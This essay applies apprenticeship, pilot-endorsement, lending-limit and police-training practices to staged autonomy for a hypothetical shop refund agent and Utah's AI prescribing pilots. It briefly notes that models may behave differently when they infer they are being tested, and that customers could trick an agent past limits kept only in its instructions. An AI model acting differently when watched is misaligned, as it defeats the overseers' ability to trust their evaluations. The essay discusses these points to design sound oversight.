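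The person in the shop most like a coach is whoever wrote the agent's instructions. Someone else should sign off, because she wants the agent to succeed, and if she has misunderstood part of the refund policy, her tests probably contain the same mistake. The shop could also borrow the idea of a committee, since different people see different failures. Customer service hears from honest customers the agent refused, finance sees the payments, and whoever deals with the banks sees the disputes. In a small shop, it would be enough for these three people to compare notes for an hour every few months.

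Flight instructors may not endorse themselves, even for their own flight reviews. *The Digital Apprentice* describes a design in which an agent likewise cannot promote itself. The shop should also bar a second copy of the same model from approving the agent's promotion. The copy could help find errors, but it would probably share any misreading of the policy by the first, so its approval would be close to a self-endorsement.

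An employer that gives an apprentice credit for existing skills must pay the wages for the higher step. The shop, however, saves money when it promotes its agent, because employees spend less time on review. It therefore has a reason to promote too early, and more reason than most employers to keep the decision away from whoever is responsible for the staffing budget.

### Permission for a particular aircraft

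The rules tying permission to equipment and conditions apply best to agents. The aircraft's make and model correspond to the agent version, the airport to the shop's products and customers, and the night endorsement to hours when no employee is on duty. A sign-off that says only "approved for refunds" is as unhelpful as a student pilot's endorsement that says only "safe to fly." The shop should record which version it tested, under which refund policy, for which products and at what supervision level.

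The shop can also enforce these limits more easily than an airport can. A student with a daytime endorsement could still take off after dark, but the shop's software can block a payment if the agent's version differs from the one on the sign-off, or if the order contains a product that wasn't on sale when the agent was tested. It is harder to decide how much the shop must retest after a small update, and the aviation rules don't settle this. They let a student train and show proficiency in a similar model of aircraft, but the endorsement still names the specific model the student will fly.

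"Known circumstances" is the weak point, because the shop can't easily check them in advance. An instructor can look at the sky and the wind forecast, but the shop may not notice a change in what customers ask for, or in how they cheat, until some refunds have gone wrong.

### Why an unchanging agent still needs an expiry date

A pilot who hasn't landed for three months may have become worse at landing, but an unchanged agent doesn't get worse at judging stained coats after three months without seeing one. If fading skill were the only reason for recency rules, a company could ignore them for such an agent.

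But much can change around the agent in three months. The shop may have rewritten its policy or started selling wool that stains in the rain. Customers may have begun to send computer-generated photographs of damage that never happened. The agent is the same, but the shop's evidence about it comes from requests unlike those it now gets. The ground hour of a flight review is a better model here than the three landings, because it checks whether the pilot knows the current rules, not just whether the pilot can still fly.

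When the shop makes a change itself, permission should lapse immediately. An expiry date is for changes that nobody announced, but relying on it alone can leave them undetected for weeks. If permission lasts 90 days and a change is equally likely to begin on any of them, the change will have been in effect for 45 days on average by the time of the review. At 200 requests a day, a change that makes the agent wrong in 2% of cases would by then have produced 180 wrong decisions. The shop therefore also needs to recheck a sample every week.

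Automatic lapse is useful because permission ends even if everybody forgets about it. Without an expiry date, an agent keeps its freedom until somebody is worried enough to object. Renewal should require fresh evidence, though, as it does for pilots. If the head of customer service can renew by clicking a box, the shop will soon be renewing permissions without checking the agent's recent work.

When a sign-off lapses, the agent can move to a lower level of autonomy instead of being switched off. A pilot who is out of practice first loses the right to carry passengers, but can still fly alone to regain it. Similarly, the refund agent could return to drafting replies for employees to approve, so the shop can keep serving customers while it collects new evidence.

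Recency rules in their original form are better suited to the employees who judge the agent. Somebody who stopped deciding refunds a year ago may no longer know the policy well enough to spot a bad decision. Similarly, under the eCFR's *Recent experience requirements for flight instructor certification*, an instructor's privileges stop after 24 months unless the instructor has met one of several conditions, such as passing a test or completing a refresher course. The shop could have its reviewers decide some requests every month before they see the agent's answer.

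### The person who signs

A flight instructor signs as an individual. When an instructor approves a pilot to fly an aircraft that requires no type rating, the FAA's handbook says the instructor "accepts major responsibility for the safety of future passengers". The handbook tells the instructor to record exactly what the check covered, which helps the pilot and protects the instructor if anyone asks questions later. Instructors must keep records of their endorsements for at least three years.

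One way for instructors to keep their privileges is to have endorsed at least five applicants for a practical test in the past 24 months, with at least 80% passing at the first attempt. This is a loose filter, because if each of five students has only a 60% chance of passing, at least four will still pass about a third of the time. A shop that promotes an agent twice a year would learn even less from counting how many promotions turned out well. It could learn more by asking the signer to predict the agent's error rate beforehand and comparing the prediction with the rate measured in the weekly samples.

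It is still worth having one named person sign off on an agent, because a committee can otherwise approve something that none of its members would have approved alone. In medicine, the committee advises and the director decides. But the signer at the shop is in a weaker position than a flight instructor. She didn't train the model and can't find out everything about how its developer did, and her signature covers thousands of customers at once. It is fair to hold her responsible for the decision to use this version on this task with this much supervision. Holding her responsible for every mistake the model makes would mostly teach her to sign nothing, or to sign whatever her manager puts in front of her.

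She therefore has to be free to refuse, and the shop needs to know what happens if she does. If an instructor refuses to sign off, they explain the problems to the pilot and arrange more lessons, or may send the pilot to another instructor. The shop can't arrange lessons for a fixed agent, so it has to either change the agent and ask her to judge the new version, or give the agent a smaller task.

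### Taking permission away

Hospitals are rightly slow to withdraw a resident's standing, because the resident has years of training and a career at stake and may have been the victim of a prejudiced supervisor. Yale New Haven Hospital's *Clinical Competency Committee* policy requires the committee and a designated institutional official to review any recommendation for probation, suspension or dismissal before the programme acts on it. In the meantime, an attending who is worried about a patient can supervise the resident more closely that night without going to a committee.

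The refund agent has no career that a demotion could harm, so the shop can promote it slowly and demote it quickly. Any employee on duty should be able to return the agent to drafting at once, but only the signer should be able to restore its autonomy. Some demotions will be mistaken and take up a few hours of staff time, but that does less harm than letting a bad payment rule run over a weekend. Demotion becomes harder in practice once everyone relies on the agent, as with the resident who can be called at three in the morning, because the shop may no longer have enough people at work to do without it.

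A sign-off for the shop's agent might look like this.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Signed by | The head of customer service, after reading the evidence with a colleague from finance and the person who handles bank disputes; none of them wrote the agent's instructions |
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and memory in use on 1 September |
| Task and level | Refunds in store credit up to £50, at level 4; refunds to a card stay at level 2 |
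| Conditions | The refund policy of 1 September; products on sale at that date |
| Evidence | 400 old requests with known answers, with stained clothing reported separately; 3,000 supervised requests; a test with the payment system failing |
| Lapses | On 5 November, or at once if the version, policy or product range changes |
| After a lapse | Level 2 until someone signs again |
| Who may withdraw it | Any employee on duty |

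The permission is deliberately set to expire in November. If it expired just after Christmas, when customers return unwanted presents, the head of customer service would have hundreds of refunds waiting and a strong incentive to renew it without review.

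## Limited authority for new employees

The £50 limit in the refund agent's sign-off is an authority limit, a cap on what a person or agent may commit to alone. Employers routinely set such limits for new staff. A shop assistant may be able to refund a kettle but not a sofa, and a junior buyer may need a second signature above a certain sum. Unlike a rating or a test, a cap limits the damage from a bad promotion even if everyone has misjudged the candidate.

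### What a new lender may approve

Most banks' policies name who may approve loans, change their terms and grant exceptions, according to *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a June 2026 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The approver can be one person or a committee, and their authority can be limited to a sum of money or a percentage of the bank's capital.

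An outline from the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, describes what a bank's schedule of lending limits should cover. The board of directors sets how much each employee may approve, based on title, experience and area of responsibility. The schedule also covers secured loans, unsecured loans and overdrafts, and allows a group such as a committee to approve larger sums than its members could alone.

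At an imaginary bank, a new lender might approve loans of up to $50,000 against a house but only $10,000 without security. If a customer wants $60,000, the lender prepares the file and a senior colleague decides. The lender may be capable of judging the larger loan, but the bank doesn't want to test her judgment with $60,000 at risk.

Insurers commonly limit new underwriters in much the same way. For example, an underwriter who is allowed to insure shops up to a certain value must refer any fireworks factory to a senior colleague, whatever its value. Before raising the limit, a manager can read a sample of the underwriter's files. Waiting to see how the policies turn out would take too long, because a badly chosen policy can go years without a claim.

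The OCC prefers precise rules. For example, it criticises policies that allow loans to businesses with a "reasonable" operating history instead of requiring a specific number of years. But it warns that if a policy is too detailed, exceptions can become the norm. The shop would have this problem if it capped its agent's refunds at £5, because employees would have to approve hundreds of larger refunds a week and would soon stop reading them.

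Banks also try to prevent the person who approves a loan from paying out the money. The staff who pay it out typically don't report to lending managers, and the OCC notes that banks have suffered losses that this separation could have prevented. The refund agent should likewise send its request to payment software that checks the limit independently. If the £50 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, a customer may be able to persuade the agent to exceed it.

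Software can enforce a limit on money more easily than a limit on the type of case. It can check whether £60 exceeds a £50 limit without understanding the case. But a rule that sends every injury claim to a person requires something to recognise that a message about a burnt hand is an injury claim, and in most shops the agent will have to do that.

### A police recruit's first months on patrol

In 1969 the San Jose Police Department in California hired a young officer who was popular with his colleagues but had the wrong temperament for the work. According to its *Field Training Officer (FTO) Program*, the department had too little documentation to justify dismissing him. The following spring he sped through a red light when he was not responding to an emergency, and the collision killed a young passenger. His case resembles the promotion by default that ten Cate and Taylor warn about.

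In 1972 the department began assigning experienced patrol officers to train recruits and write daily reports on them. In the first year, 42 trainers wrote 3,500 reports on 125 recruits, or 28 per recruit. An officer with a master's degree in psychology read all the reports, extracted 10,000 descriptions of behaviour and condensed them into 31 traits. Trainers then scored recruits on each trait from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (superior), and two sergeants wrote guidelines for scoring. The current programme has 30 categories and lasts about four months.

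In the San Jose Police Department's *Field Training Program*, a recruit spends two weeks watching her first trainer patrol, then four weeks patrolling with that trainer. She then spends four weeks with a second trainer on another shift and, after changing shifts again, four more with a third. Finally, she returns to the first trainer, who wears plain clothes and only observes while she works as if alone.

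If her ratings are satisfactory, she then patrols solo. Her supervisors evaluate her every two weeks at first, then monthly. At ten months she faces a board of supervisors and commanders, and the result determines whether she keeps the job. The San Diego Police Department (2024) rotates its recruits even more, through four trainers at four commands.

Rotating recruits among trainers and shifts makes the result depend less on one trainer's strictness. It also varies the calls they handle, since night shifts bring different calls from day shifts. The plain-clothes phase tests the recruit's initiative. Because the trainer only observes, the recruit has to decide when to act and can't wait to see whether the trainer will step in.

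California adopted the San Jose model as its state standard in 1974, and police forces in other countries have copied it. This shows that police chiefs found it useful, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how its graduates perform. The San Jose department also aims for 90% of recruits to succeed, which gives trainers a reason to grade generously. Recruits in the last phase still know that a trainer is beside them, so they may behave differently when they patrol alone.

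### When probation ends

*The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) measured how employees' behaviour changed when their probation ended. The study covered 858 people who started white-collar jobs at a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, an employee could challenge a dismissal in court, and if the judge found it unjustified, the bank had to take the employee back and pay the lost wages.

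Ichino and Riphahn used the bank's sick-leave records for each employee's first 52 weeks to compare the same people during and after probation. In *Absenteeism and employment protection* (2004), they report that new employees missed 0.68% of their working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards. Over a full year of work, those rates amount to just under two days and about four days. Adjusting for the month of hiring, the employee's characteristics and the branch barely changed the result.

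Absence jumped when probation ended, particularly among men. This timing suggests that job security caused the increase. If employees had been relaxing as they settled in, or learning how much sick leave their colleagues took, absence should have risen gradually over the year.

Some of the extra absence may have been sensible. Ichino and Riphahn note that an employee who fears dismissal may come to work with flu and infect the rest of the branch. Ichino and Riphahn also had no measure of how well people did their jobs or how closely managers watched them. But a manager who used absences during the 12 weeks of probation to predict sick leave for the rest of the year would have predicted less than half the true amount.

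The refund agent has no job to lose, so it has no reason to relax after promotion, although models sometimes behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. The shop can remove one obvious clue by giving the agent the same instructions before and after promotion. If those instructions include a statement that an employee will check every draft, the shop will have to delete it on promotion and will then be using a version of the agent it has never observed.

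The people around the agent may change their behavior more than the agent does. An employee who used to approve every refund may pay less attention once they only review a sample afterwards. Customers may also discover that nobody looks at their photographs before the shop pays, and dishonest ones can take advantage. The shop's record from the drafting stage doesn't include such customers, because a person was still checking the photographs before each payment.

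### The best seller as manager

Even if someone's conduct stays the same after promotion, the new job may need different abilities. *The Peter Principle*, a satirical 1969 book, claimed that employees rise to their level of incompetence because employers keep promoting people who are good at their current jobs. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested this with records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to management.

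Firms strongly favoured good sellers when promoting workers to manager. A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to become a manager in a given month. Benson and colleagues measured how well the new managers did by comparing the same salespeople's sales under different managers. This avoids giving a manager credit for inheriting a strong team.

Salespeople who sold more before promotion made worse managers. When a new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate's sales were about 6% lower. For a typical team of five, that adds up to nearly a third of one person's sales. The estimate comes from 1,039 managers and is fairly imprecise, statistically significant only at the 10% level.

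It could also be misleading, because mediocre sellers who are promoted to manager have probably impressed somebody in another way and may be unusually good candidates. Benson and colleagues therefore examined borderline promotions, which happened only because a firm was promoting many people that month. Among these candidates too, the stronger sellers made worse managers, which suggests that firms were accepting weaker management skills from people with high sales.

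Credit sharing was a more useful part of the sales record. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them. Benson and colleagues estimate that managers would have been 30% better, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales, if firms had chosen them purely for management ability.

The firms may still have been right to promote their best sellers, because the prospect of promotion encourages everyone else to sell. Firms with strong performance pay, which had another way to motivate people, gave sales less weight in promotions. So did firms whose managers ran large teams, where a bad manager does more damage. A fixed agent won't write better drafts in the hope of promotion, so the shop can decide whether to promote it based only on how well it expects the agent to do the next job.

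### Drafting and acting alone

Drafting refunds for review is a different task from issuing them without review, though the two look more alike than selling and managing do. An employee who reads a draft may remember that someone at the same address claimed for a broken kettle last week. An agent acting alone has to find such history itself or pass the case on. It also has to handle what follows, such as a failed payment or a furious reply to a refusal.

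Choosing between versions of an agent by their drafting records can even lead to the wrong choice. If one version leaves doubtful cases for employees to decide, they will send fewer of its drafts unchanged, but that version may be safer to leave unsupervised, like the resident who knew when to call the attending.

The shop could copy San Jose's plain-clothes phase before letting the agent act alone. For a few hundred requests, the agent would handle everything from the first message to the payment while an employee watched and stepped in only to prevent serious harm. She would note each point where she would normally have taken over. Unlike a trainer sitting in the car, she can watch without the agent knowing, as long as nothing in its instructions or tools mentions her.

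The Peter Principle applies more directly to level 5 in the shop's scheme, where the agent approves refunds that other agents have prepared. Finding a mistake in someone else's reasoning is a different skill from deciding whether to give a refund, so the shop should test for it separately by planting errors in old cases and counting how many the agent catches.

### Agents with job titles

Some governance schemes already treat agents as new employees. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has four levels of autonomy, called Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. The alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, chose job titles to encourage companies to think of agents as "digital employees". Its *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), published in June, keeps the same four levels.

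| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy required | Who must approve the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None | None | No promotion needed |
| Junior | Propose actions that a person must approve | 2 weeks | None | Technical and business owners |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus the security team |
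| Principal | Act alone within its domain and pass on unusual cases | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus the risk committee |

An agent must pass five gates for each promotion: accuracy, the approvals, a security review, evidence that it is useful to the business, and no critical incidents at its current level. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. These rules are more specific than those in most schemes for AI autonomy.

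The evidence could be better, though. In four weeks, an agent that handles 200 requests a day makes 5,600 decisions, but one that handles five a day makes only 140. If the agent doesn't change, the number of cases that somebody has checked matters much more than how long it has worked.

The 95% is also ambiguous. It refers to the agent's accuracy in one place and to the share of its recommendations that people accept in another. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue as a risk for Junior agents, so an agent could qualify for promotion because its reviewers had stopped reading its recommendations before accepting them.

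The framework lists customer refunds "within limits" as an example of work for a Senior agent, but it requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to trick the agent, only before promotion to Principal. A refund agent needs this testing before it can pay anyone on its own, because it deals with strangers who may be lying to get money. The Senior level does require penetration testing, but that normally looks for ways to break into the software, and a fraudster could deceive the agent with a convincing photograph without breaking in.

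In the framework's one practical case, an unnamed healthcare IT team kept its agent at the Intern level for two weeks, then let it propose fixes that people had to approve. They approved more than 95% without changes. The account ends before the agent acts alone, so it doesn't show whether the thresholds work or how well those approvals predicted the agent's later performance.

Job titles can also imply abilities that a company has not tested. A senior employee has usually done many kinds of work and can handle something new, but a Senior agent may have passed its gates only on cases involving cracked kettles. "Principal" is an even odder title for an agent, because in law the principal is the person an agent acts for.

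### A cap on each refund and a cap on the total

The £50 cap limits the damage if the shop has promoted the wrong agent, even if the shop doesn't know how good the agent is. The shop's test may have been too easy, or its employees too generous, but the agent still can't give anyone more than £50.

But a small loss in each case can become a large one over thousands of cases. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and nobody notices a fault for a week, the most it can lose is:

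£50 × 200 requests × 7 days = £70,000

Lenders have a similar problem when several loans can go bad for the same reason. The OCC's handbook therefore describes limits on a bank's total lending and on its concentration in particular types of loan, as well as on individual approvals. Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, must also limit commercial lending to any one borrower. The *Commercial Loan Policy* of the NCUA, the American regulator of credit unions, normally sets that limit at 15% of the credit union's net worth or $100,000, whichever is greater. The credit union can lend the borrower a further 10% of its net worth if readily marketable collateral fully secures the extra amount.

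The credit union rule counts associated borrowers as a group. Ten loans to companies with the same owner may all fail together. Refunds to 200 unrelated customers carry a similar risk when one agent makes all the decisions, because a single misreading of the policy can affect every refund.

So the shop also needs a cap on the total. Suppose the agent normally gives out £2,000 a day in store credit, and the shop sets a daily cap of £3,000. If a fault makes the agent give every customer £50, it will reach the cap after 60 customers. The payment software should then return the agent to drafting until someone has investigated. If the cap instead resets at midnight, the shop could lose another £3,000 the next day.

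The shop should also count refunds by customer and by order, because two refunds of £45 on one £90 order would otherwise avoid the £50 limit. It could group accounts that share an address or a payment card, as lenders group associated borrowers. Some honest customers who share a flat would then have to wait for an employee to review their requests, which seems acceptable.

A total cap is good at stopping sudden faults but can miss slow ones. An agent that wrongly gives away an extra £500 a day will stay below the £3,000 cap and cost the shop £3,500 a week. Employees still have to recheck a sample of cases to find that kind of error. A lower cap would catch more errors, but it would also stop the agent on busy days when nothing was wrong.

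Neither cap protects honest customers from wrongful refusals. A refusal costs the shop nothing that day, so an agent that refused everyone would never reach a spending limit. The shop could also limit refusals. If the agent usually refuses 15% of requests but refuses 40% one morning, the software should send that morning's remaining requests to an employee.

If the agent does well, the shop may want to raise the cap on each refund to £100. It can collect evidence beforehand by having the agent draft decisions on orders between £50 and £100 while employees continue to decide them, much as a new lender prepares files for loans she can't yet approve. Someone should read the agent's drafts before the increase, checking especially for fraud, since customers have more to gain by lying to get a £100 refund than a £20 one. The shop should also recalculate the daily total, because at £100 each the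 agent could reach £3,000 after 30 refunds.

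## Staged release of medical AI modelled on clinical training

Utah has agreements with two companies to loosen supervision of a prescribing AI in stages, much as a hospital does with a resident. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew some medicines. In October the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. Under both agreements, physicians approve every prescription in the first stage and check only a sample in the last. Doctronic's AI was still in the first stage in early November, so its results come from a period when a physician checked every case.

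### What Doctronic's AI may do

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic needed such a suspension because state and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can't waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

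The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. The agreement lists 192 medicines, from vitamin E to drugs that prevent blood clots.

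A patient first proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI matches the names, reads the drug and dose, and checks the prescription network Surescripts for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the necessary laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

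This is a good task description by the standards of medical educators. It sets clear limits and names the cases that fall outside them, and three parties can call for help.

The evidence Doctronic offered beforehand was less well matched to the task. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on the same heart medicine for another 90 days.

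### 250 patients for 192 medicines

In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and each quarter they review the cases the AI passed on.

The agreement sets the first phase at "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and the second at the next 1,000, with no separate count for any group of medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on a website about AI in medicine, describes the first phase as covering 250 requests in each group, which the agreement does not support.

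The agreement sorts the medicines into nine classes, so counting each class separately would have required 2,250 patients in the first phase. With a single count, 250 patients who each renewed one medicine would provide an average of 1.3 cases per medicine. But most of these patients will be taking a few common drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, so physicians could finish the first phase without seeing one renewal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

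Pooling the cases makes some sense because the AI checks identities, reads labels and takes histories in the same way for every medicine, so a mistake in one of those steps should show up whichever medicine is being renewed. But the AI also has to know which side effects and tests matter for each drug, and a hundred good renewals of a cholesterol medicine are little evidence that it knows this for flecainide. An educator would probably release the medicines a class at a time and keep the rare or risky ones under review for longer.

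The agreement is also vague about what the AI has to achieve. The measures for the first phase are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of these measures has a pass mark, so, read literally, the agreement lets the AI move to the next phase once it has processed enough patients.

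State officials have since described a stricter rule. They promised in a letter of April 21, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second could begin. They seem to mean it, since Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. By then the pilot had probably passed 250 patients, although one patient can make several requests.

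Ten Cate and Taylor might approve of leaving the decision to judgement, since they have seen programmes make worse decisions by calculating competence from counts. But "consistent safety" is so vague that a company eager to reach the next stage can argue it has already met the standard, while an official nervous about a newspaper story can ask for more evidence. It would be better to keep the discretion and add a few fixed conditions, such as a maximum rate of serious disagreements.

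On the scale used for the refund agent, the first phase is level 2, because a person approves each prescription before it goes out, and the third is level 4. The second is harder to place because it depends on how soon a physician reviews the case. A mistaken renewal takes longer to do harm than a mistaken refund, since a pharmacist has to dispense the pills and the patient has to take them. A physician who reads the case within an hour can call the pharmacy, which is close to having an attending nearby, but one who reads it at the end of the month may find that the patient has taken 30 days' worth. The officials' letter describes review "soon after" the prescription goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline.

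The second phase may also have changed. The agreement requires physicians to check every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%. The report may be mistaken, but the office's director can amend the agreement in writing. If the plan has changed, the AI would go from complete review to sampling in a single step.

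### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Otherwise, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted 97% of the renewal recommendations. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and called the other 31% overly cautious. For 100 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

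| The AI's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, the second did not | 4 |
| Renew | Neither accepted the renewal as it stood | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | The physician agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | The physician would have renewed | 9 |

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. This figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If two interchangeable physicians had both read every recommendation, both would have objected in 3% of cases and only the first in 6%, so only the second would have objected in roughly another 6%. Both would then have accepted about 85% of the recommendations. The first physician's 91% agreement rate is the fairer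 summary of how often a physician agreed. The true quality of the AI's decisions could be higher or lower than any of these numbers, because physicians also make mistakes.

All these physicians worked with Doctronic, which earns more if its AI needs fewer physicians. The state's office has started an independent review. It would be useful for the outside reviewers to decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, since it is easy to approve a recommendation that seems reasonable.

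Reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so if it never asked about dizziness, they might not notice the omission. An attending physician who hears about a patient from a resident has the same problem, but can go and see the patient. A Doctronic physician would have to contact the patient, which is presumably why so many of the objections were requests for more information.

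The cautious cases deserve a more favourable reading than Doctronic has given them. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But a harmful renewal is much worse than using a few minutes of a physician's time, so the AI should hand over even cases it is fairly sure about, most of which it would have got right. A rate of 31% is therefore no sign that the AI hands over too many cases, and it might even hand over too few. Tuning would also create a new version of the agent, and the phases have no rule for restarting the count.

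About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and none scored above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

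The office had no robust evidence that the service benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It had only anecdotes, such as patients who liked being able to use the service at night or in their own language. Leaving those measurements until later is sensible for safety, but officials may have to decide whether to reduce supervision before they know what patients gain from the service.

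Journalists obtained later data showing that Doctronic had received 2,317 requests by the end of September and that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, as Nonalgorithmic reports. That is about a quarter, although the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The two figures probably measure different things. A patient whose photo of the bottle is too blurred to read, or who gives up halfway, makes a request but may never get a recommendation. The lower figure may be more relevant to whether the service improves access to medicines.

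### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new interactions, and that otherwise patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that nobody had consulted it.

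The state refused the next day. Officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group. The reply is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was worried about an AI that authorises refills by itself. Results from a phase in which a physician reviewed every renewal can't show that such an AI is safe.

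Doctronic, by contrast, argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Both descriptions can be true, because the board described what a renewal should include and the company described what often happens. The AI is a poor substitute for a careful doctor who knows the patient, because it cannot change a dose and may rely on the patient's word about her last blood test. But it may be better than a doctor who signs a stack of renewals at the end of the day, and some patients would otherwise run out of pills.

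Agreement rates can't show which comparison is right. The state would need to compare patients who renewed through Doctronic with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, looking at who kept taking their medicine, who had side effects, and whose treatment was corrected. In January, the state promised to track adherence, safety and cost (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Without a comparison group, even good results would be hard to credit to the AI.

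### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI has a bigger task, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the medicine. But it could do less harm, since it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages much like Doctronic's.

| Physician review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
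|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

A hundred patients is a small number for a task that includes diagnosing skin conditions. But the patients all have the same complaint and can receive only a few treatments, so physicians may see more examples of each decision than they will for most of Doctronic's 192 medicines. Neither number shows that serious mistakes are rare.

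The stages Bruce describes depend on how many patients the AI has treated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, requires all parties to sign any amendment to the safety plan, so Nolla can't shorten the first stage by itself. The patient count has the same weakness as the one in Doctronic's agreement, since reaching a hundred patients shows how much work the AI has done but little about how well it did it.

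In other ways the state seems to have learned from its first attempt. Nolla's 12-month term begins only when its AI is available to customers, whereas Doctronic's began when the agreement was signed in October 2025, more than two months before the public announcement. Doctronic's pilot was still running in November 2026, after its original term had ended, so the state has presumably granted the single extension that the agreement allows. Nolla's agreement also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, who can use anonymised patient data to check its results, and it bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes.

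Utah approved three new health pilots in October, including work in women's health. The pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

### A legal definition of review

On November 24 the state office posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of AI system. An assistive system drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a professional reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

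For review to be "meaningful", a licensed professional must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does checking afterwards or making sure that somebody has filled in every box. Giving the clinician a chance to cancel an output that will otherwise take effect doesn't count either, which would rule out the half-hour hold on the refund agent's payments. The definition also excludes review by a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information. This last exclusion is the most valuable, because it covers the tired employee who presses "approve" all afternoon. It is also the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how many cases are too many.

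By this definition, only the first phase of Doctronic's pilot involves meaningful review. The draft would allow the two more independent classes to operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. An AI that did well in all three phases would still have no permanent right to work alone unless lawmakers created one.

The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it is for, and who may act on its output. They would have to name who is told about failures and who answers legal claims. This record resembles the shop's sign-off, but it lists facts about a tool rather than a person's judgement that the tool is ready.

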